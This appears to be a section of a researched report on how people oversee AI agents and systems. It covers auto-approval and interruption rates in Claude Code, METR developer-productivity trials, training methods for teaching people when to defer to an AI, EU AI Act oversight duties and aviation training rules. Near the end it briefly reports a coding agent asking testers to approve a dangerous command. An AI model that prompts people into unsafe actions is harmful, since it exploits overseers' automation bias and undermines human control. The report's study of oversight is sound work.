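The average rate of auto-approval can rise with experience even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always use auto-approval and 800 never do. If 48 of the 200 and 72 of the 800 go on to reach 750 sessions, the rate rises from 20% at the start to 40% among those who remain, because people who use auto-approval were 2.7 times as likely to get that far. Such a difference is plausible, since someone who does not have to approve each action can get through more sessions in a day. Anthropic could check by looking at the first 50 sessions of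 people who later reached 750. If they already used auto-approval 40% of the time, the rise in the average would not be evidence of learning.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder work. People interrupt Claude more often on complex tasks, so harder tasks would raise the interruption rate even if users supervised as before. In the later study, Anthropic estimated that the value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

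New users began by approving every action because that was the default, so some of the later rise in auto-approval may come from people who wanted to give the agent more autonomy all along and then found the setting. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced human approval with an automated safety check as the default on several of its plans. New users on those plans now start without approving each action, so researchers cannot compare their behaviour directly with the earlier auto-approval curve.

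Claude also changed. A user's tenth and 700th sessions may be months apart and involve different models, so she may give Claude more freedom because it has improved rather than because she understands it better. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic argues that better models cannot fully explain growing autonomy, because the longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. But users may need weeks to adjust to a new model, which would also produce a smooth rise. A new model can also set back their understanding if it makes different mistakes, as the updated AI did in the assembly-line game.

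Anthropic sells the product it is reporting on, and it uses the results to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. Outsiders cannot inspect the private sessions, and Claude did much of the classification. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions that offer a partial check. Their users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and the rate stayed stable over calendar time. The researchers did not sort users by experience, so this neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's finding that interruptions rise with experience.

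The two sources also disagree about how often Claude asks for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude stops to ask more often than users interrupt it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns. The users in the Baumann study were early adopters working on public projects, and the two groups of researchers may have counted questions differently.

### What expertise and experience add

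Knowing the task seems to help people get good results from an agent. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. The ratings measure knowledge of the task, not the tool, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules a Python program must enforce and notices when it breaks one.

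Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. The comparisons in the table adjust for differences in the type of work, its estimated value and the month.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
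| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

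Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. Claude judged both from the same transcript, and a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than one who keeps running into errors. Experts may also run more tests, which would leave more evidence of success even if their results were no better.

Even so, knowing the task plausibly helps people catch an agent's errors, as it seems to have done for the Stall Catchers players. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) offers similar evidence from 6,819 accepted code changes that agents wrote. Core members of a software project reviewed the agents' work more deeply than occasional contributors, who tended to accept changes before verification was complete.

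The study cannot show how people improve with practice, because its 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. Anthropic (2026) came closer to measuring practice in a report on Claude's chat service. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 3 to 4 points more often after adjusting for the task and other differences. The difference is small, and people who found Claude unhelpful may have left before they could count as long-term users. The long-term users were also more likely to work through problems with Claude and less likely to hand over whole tasks, so experience does not always lead people to give an AI more freedom.

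### Belief against measurement

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge an AI's usefulness correctly, which success rates do not show. The study was a randomized trial for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features. The developers recorded how long each task took.

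Tasks took developers 19% longer with AI. Before the tasks, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

These developers were neither careless nor generally bad at estimating time. Three-quarters said they read every line of code the AI wrote, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6. They could apparently recognize individual errors and still misjudge the AI's overall effect on their work.

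Ordinary work gives little feedback on that question. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. In the trial, each developer did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and tasks differ in length by far more than 19%, so even a developer who compared her own records would have struggled to see the slowdown. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which may have made it feel faster. That would be a sensible reason to keep using it, and 69% continued with Cursor after the trial.

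Practice did not clearly help. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, but a second, who later reported over 100 hours, was slower. Including both reduced the estimated gain for experienced users to about zero, though two people are too few to show what long practice does.

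In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the results METR (2026) published in February.

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

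METR considers these new estimates unreliable, mainly because developers' beliefs about AI affected which developers and tasks were included in the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks in the same way. Lower pay probably also discouraged people from joining the new trial.

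An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated how much the missing tasks and people might have affected the result. Under assumptions chosen to favour large effects, the estimated overall speedup rose from about 6% to 20%. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

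People's own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed. That would mean a 67% cut in task time, far more than either group in the follow-up achieved. The comparison is loose because the survey covered different people, newer tools and work that respondents might not have attempted without AI. They reported a smaller median increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times.

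METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. But they may also have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps with less.

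## Preparing people to oversee an AI

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, and many car owners still misjudged their cruise control after six months. Employers therefore have reason to prepare people before they supervise an AI instead of letting them learn on the job. EU law will require some preparation from December 2027, and aviation law already requires a great deal.

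### How long rare failures take to appear

The estimates of how many drives it takes to meet a rare traffic situation come from a formula that also applies to an AI's failures. Suppose an AI fails in a fraction p of episodes, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. The chance that Ruth sees no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which happens at

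n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

The table rounds n up to whole episodes and assumes that Ruth plays five games an evening.

| Share of games with a failure | Games needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Evenings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 |

For small p, n is close to 3/p, so a failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as many games to appear. These numbers hold only if Ruth recognizes every failure she sees. If she notices only half of them, a 1% failure rate looks to her like 0.5%, and she needs 598 games instead of 299.

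Ruth cannot learn where the error boundary is from seeing one failure. Suppose her cooking partner stops moving whenever something lies between it and the stove, which happens in 1% of games. The obstacle is a dropped plate half the time and a dropped onion the other half. If Ruth first sees the partner stop in front of a plate, she may decide that only plates stop it and go on leaving onions on the floor. She needs about 730 games for a 95% chance of seeing both cases. She also has to find out whether similar situations, such as an obstacle beside the partner's path, stop it too. If the partner sometimes gets past obstacles, she has to see each case repeatedly.

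A developer can run thousands of test games and tell Ruth what went wrong in them. That could save her years of play if she understands the information and acts on it.

### Reading about a teammate or practising with it

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues compared two ways of preparing people to work with an AI. Their 60 participants, most of them regular gamers, each flew one aircraft in a surveillance game while the AI flew another. The team had to find targets, work out which were hostile and identify the hostile targets' weapons. Players could identify a target from a safe distance, but identifying a weapon meant flying within its range. The AI's aircraft withstood damage better than the player's.

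Players could let the AI set its own priorities, tell it what to look for and in which part of the map, or steer it to particular points. The researchers divided them into three groups of 20:

- The document group read a six-page description of how the AI chose its path and targets, and of its strengths and weaknesses. It resembled a model card, the summary that developers often publish with an AI model.
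- The practice group played a training round with the AI in which nothing was at stake.
- The control group learned only how to give the AI commands.

The document and control groups also had a training round, but without the AI. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes with it and took a three-question quiz on what it would do in particular situations.

| Measure | Document group | Practice group | Control group |
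|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Knew whether it prefers a distant cluster or one nearby target | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Knew whether it makes detours to nearby targets | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Knew whether six extra targets draw it to an area | 45% | 47% | 30% |
| Average game score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |

Neither kind of preparation significantly improved quiz scores (p = 0.37), and game scores were almost the same in all three groups. But the quiz was a weak test. If each question had two possible answers, as the published example does, guessing would give an average score of 1.5, and groups of 20 would be too small to reliably detect differences of less than about three-quarters of a question. Everyone had also spent 16 minutes with the AI before the quiz, so it measured only whatever advantage remained after that experience. The document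 may still have taught people more than the control group knew at the start.

Answers to the question about six extra targets show how hard it can be to use a written rule. When the AI set its own priorities, it favoured an area only if it had at least seven more targets than any other. Fewer than half of the document group answered correctly. In interviews, most participants said the formulas behind the AI's priorities were too complex to be useful during play.

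Preparation had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. Both prepared groups were more likely than the control group to send the AI's tougher aircraft to identify weapons. The difference was largest in the first two rounds, after which the control group began to do the same. Preparation therefore seems to have saved people about two rounds, or eight minutes, of working this out. But eight people in the document group said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read.

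Many in the document group then took the strategy too far by leaving all the dangerous work to the AI. A team that identified every target and kept the player's aircraft undamaged earned about 1,300 points. To score much more, it had to finish early, which earned 15 points per second but required identifying every weapon. The AI could not do that alone in four minutes, so the player had to take some risk too. Some players gained up to 1,260 points this way, though many lost more from damage than they gained. Scores varied less in the document group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

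Practice made people more willing to experiment. The practice group let the AI set its own priorities more often in the first two rounds, and eight of its members said this worked well, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people in the other groups avoided the setting because they did not understand it and would not try it when points were at stake. The practice group had played one more round with the AI than the other groups, so part of its advantage may have come from extra experience.

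Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free exploration, but they did not test the combination. Their AI was easy to document because it followed fixed rules that its designers knew. A document of the same length for a neural network could list known failures, but usually not the rule that produces them.

### Teaching people when to defer

If nobody can write down an AI's rules, a trainer can still show people examples of where it succeeds and fails. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for choosing them. They assume that a learner follows her existing habits until she has studied an example, and then applies its lesson to every case that seems similar enough. The method has four steps:

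1. For each case in a collection with known answers, determine whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. This gives the better decision for that case, either answering alone or deferring to the AI.
2. Consider every case as a possible teaching example, and every possible range of similar cases to which its lesson could apply.
3. Choose the example and range that would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together.
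4. Add further examples in the same way until there are enough.

In the strictest version, a range can include only cases where the same decision is better. If the AI is good at questions about soccer and bad at questions about American football, the lesson about soccer can't also cover American football.

Choosing one example at a time may miss the best set, but the researchers proved that the strict version achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in errors. For example, if a learner makes 30 errors before teaching and would make 10 after the best set of examples, the strict version leaves her with at most about 17. The proof holds only for people who learn the way the researchers assume.

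Simulated learners who followed the assumptions exactly needed very little teaching. In a test with photographs, the simulated person recognized six of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed the rest. Four chosen examples raised the accuracy of the person and the AI together from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random examples raised it to 95.3%. Perfect decisions about when to defer would have given 97.9%.

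Mozannar and colleagues then tried the method on online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The questions covered 11 topics, and a simulated AI was always right on some and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers studied nine examples, each from a different topic. For each example, they answered the question or let the AI answer it, then saw the AI's answer and the right one. They also compared two contrasting cases and wrote down a lesson about when to use the AI.

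The workers then answered 15 new questions without feedback, with their lessons on the screen. The AI was right on seven of these. Workers had to decide whether to use the AI's answer before seeing it. A second group of 50 had no teaching but saw the AI's answer before they decided. A third group studied examples chosen by an older method and did not see the contrasting cases. Scores in the table, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

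| Group | Workers | Overall score | Score when answering themselves | Score when using the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teaching method | 50 | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| – wrote the right lessons | 25 | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| – wrote other lessons | 25 | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| Older teaching method | 50 | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching, saw the AI's answer | 50 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

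Workers taught by the new method did as well overall as those who could see the AI's answers. They were better at recognizing when to answer a question themselves, but not at recognizing when to use the AI. Someone who used the AI at random would score about 47 on those questions, because the AI was right on seven out of 15. Workers who had written the right lessons scored only 53.4, although following their lessons would have brought them close to 100 on the nine topics they had studied. They correctly wrote down where the AI failed but often used it there anyway, some perhaps to avoid reading a long passage.

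The teaching failed more completely for the other half of the group. Fourteen workers wrote lessons that were too broad or too narrow, or that described the type of question instead of its topic. One overly broad lesson was that the AI is good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. Another eleven wrote lessons unrelated to the pattern. Even fewer workers, 14 of 50, wrote the right lessons with the older method.

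Workers who wrote the right lessons also did better on the test, but this does not prove that the lessons helped them, because careful readers would probably do better at both. The experiment had no group that studied randomly chosen examples, so it cannot show how much selecting the examples reduced the experience workers needed. All the workers took the test straight after the teaching, and nobody tested whether they remembered the lessons a week later.

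The experiment may have underestimated the method's benefit because the researchers chose the examples without knowing which questions the workers found difficult. In a simulation with full information, 30 examples brought learners to within about 6 percentage points of perfect decisions. Without information about the learner's own mistakes, the gap was about 13 points, not much better than the 17 points with no teaching.

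In another respect, the task was unusually easy. Mozannar and colleagues first considered using a real AI, but found only a few small areas where its errors clustered. They instead simulated an AI with clear strengths and weaknesses so they could tell whether workers had learned the right lesson. Teaching people where a real AI makes errors would usually be harder.

A trainer has to find a type of AI failure before she can teach people to recognize it. If the failure occurs in 0.1% of cases, a collection of 5,000 cases with known answers will contain about five examples, which may be too few to reveal what they have in common.

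### What EU law requires of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The law divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider's duties are in Article 14, in the European Commission's text. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

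- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. It does not specify how much training is necessary, whether overseers must pass a test, or whether they must retrain after an update or a long break.

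Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Its amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the duties were due to start.

| Systems | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
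| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before these dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The same amendments weakened a broader duty that has applied since February 2025. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, whether or not their systems were high-risk. They now have to support the development of that literacy, but the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level.

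The oversight duties could therefore require a lot or very little, depending on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that an overseer had read a document like the one in the surveillance game, but regulators would need a test to find out whether she could predict what the AI would do. Asking overseers how well they understand the system would not be enough, since some of the most confident car owners had low scores. The Commission has to publish guidelines on both articles, and these could set a clearer standard.

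Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, because it may not change what people do. Half of the workers taught with Mozannar and colleagues' method knew which topics the AI got wrong, but they still often used it on those topics. Giving people the power to stop an AI doesn't ensure that they will stop it, either. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command when the coding agent asked them to.

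### How aviation sets an amount and an expiry date

Airline pilots also supervise automated systems that usually work, and the rules for them are much more specific. *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), generally requires a pilot to have a separate qualification for each type of airliner. To get one, she has to complete a training course and pass a practical test. For aircraft that need more than one pilot, she also has to pass a written exam with at least 100 questions. The syllabus includes the autopilot's limitations in each mode and, for aircraft with electronic displays, how to recognize computer faults.

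The US rules also require experience after the tests. Under a change announced in the Federal Register (1995), newly qualified airline pilots must fly 100 hours within 120 days to consolidate their knowledge and skills. According to *Thomas CMO 33 2013 Legal Interpretation* (2013), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, this total includes the operating experience that co-pilots gain while supervised by a check pilot, who is authorized to assess other pilots. The FAA gives 25 hours as the minimum operating experience for someone whose initial training is on jets.

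A qualified pilot can lose the right to fly if she does not practise. The US regulation *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (eCFR) requires an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, though she can make them in an approved simulator. If she has not, she must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument approach in the poorest visibility the airline is authorized for. The check pilot can ask for more before certifying her.

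| Question | Airline pilots | Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| What training do they need? | A course on the type of aircraft | Whatever is "necessary" |
| Do they take a test? | Written and practical tests (EU) | The law does not specify one |
| How much experience do they need? | 100 hours in 120 days (US) | The law sets no amount |
| When does the qualification lapse? | After 90 days without enough takeoffs and landings (US) | The law sets no limit |

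The aviation rules address both problems that drivers had with adaptive cruise control. Pilots practise rare failures in a simulator instead of waiting for one to happen, and the 90-day limit makes them less likely to return from a long break without a check. But the rules are not evidence that 100 hours or 90 days is right for aircraft, let alone for AI. A suitable number of hours would depend on how many different situations an overseer meets in an hour and how often she finds out whether the AI was right.

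### When the AI changes more often than the training

The comparison with aviation works best for an AI that stays the same. Suppose Ruth's employer requires 100 hours of experience with an AI that she supervises for ten hours a week. She finishes after ten weeks. If the developer replaces the model every 13 weeks, she has three weeks as a fully experienced overseer before some of what she knows may be out of date. Rare failures are also hard to learn in that time. At 50 episodes a week, she would see 650 before the update, enough to expect at least one example of a failure that occurs in 1% of episodes, but not of one that occurs in 0.1%.

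Aviation has rules for handling changes in aircraft. EU pilots who move to another variant of the same aircraft type must train on or study the differences. If they then go two years without flying a variant that required training, they generally have to repeat the training or pass a check. eCFR's *Subpart N* requires US airlines to keep their training material up to date for each variant and to modify a simulator when a change to the aircraft affects its performance.

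These rules depend on someone knowing what has changed. An engineer who redesigns a fuel system can tell the trainers which parts of the old procedure no longer apply, but a developer who retrains a neural network may know that it is more accurate overall without knowing which new mistakes it makes. Users may then keep trusting it where it has become worse, as in the assembly-line game.

The AI Act has no equivalent of this training for overseers. An older high-risk system comes under the Act if its design changes significantly, and its overseers then need the "necessary" competence. However, the Act does not explicitly require them to retrain after an update. Pilots of the same aircraft type also perform broadly similar tasks, while two people may use the same general-purpose AI for entirely different work. A test based on one person's work may therefore reveal little about the failures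 the other will encounter.

AI has one practical advantage over aircraft for training, because people can practise with the actual system instead of a simulator. To prepare overseers for an update, a developer could run the old and new versions on the same cases and train people on the cases where only the new version is wrong. This requires cases with known answers. For work such as advising a client, when the two versions disagreed, someone would first have to judge which was wrong.
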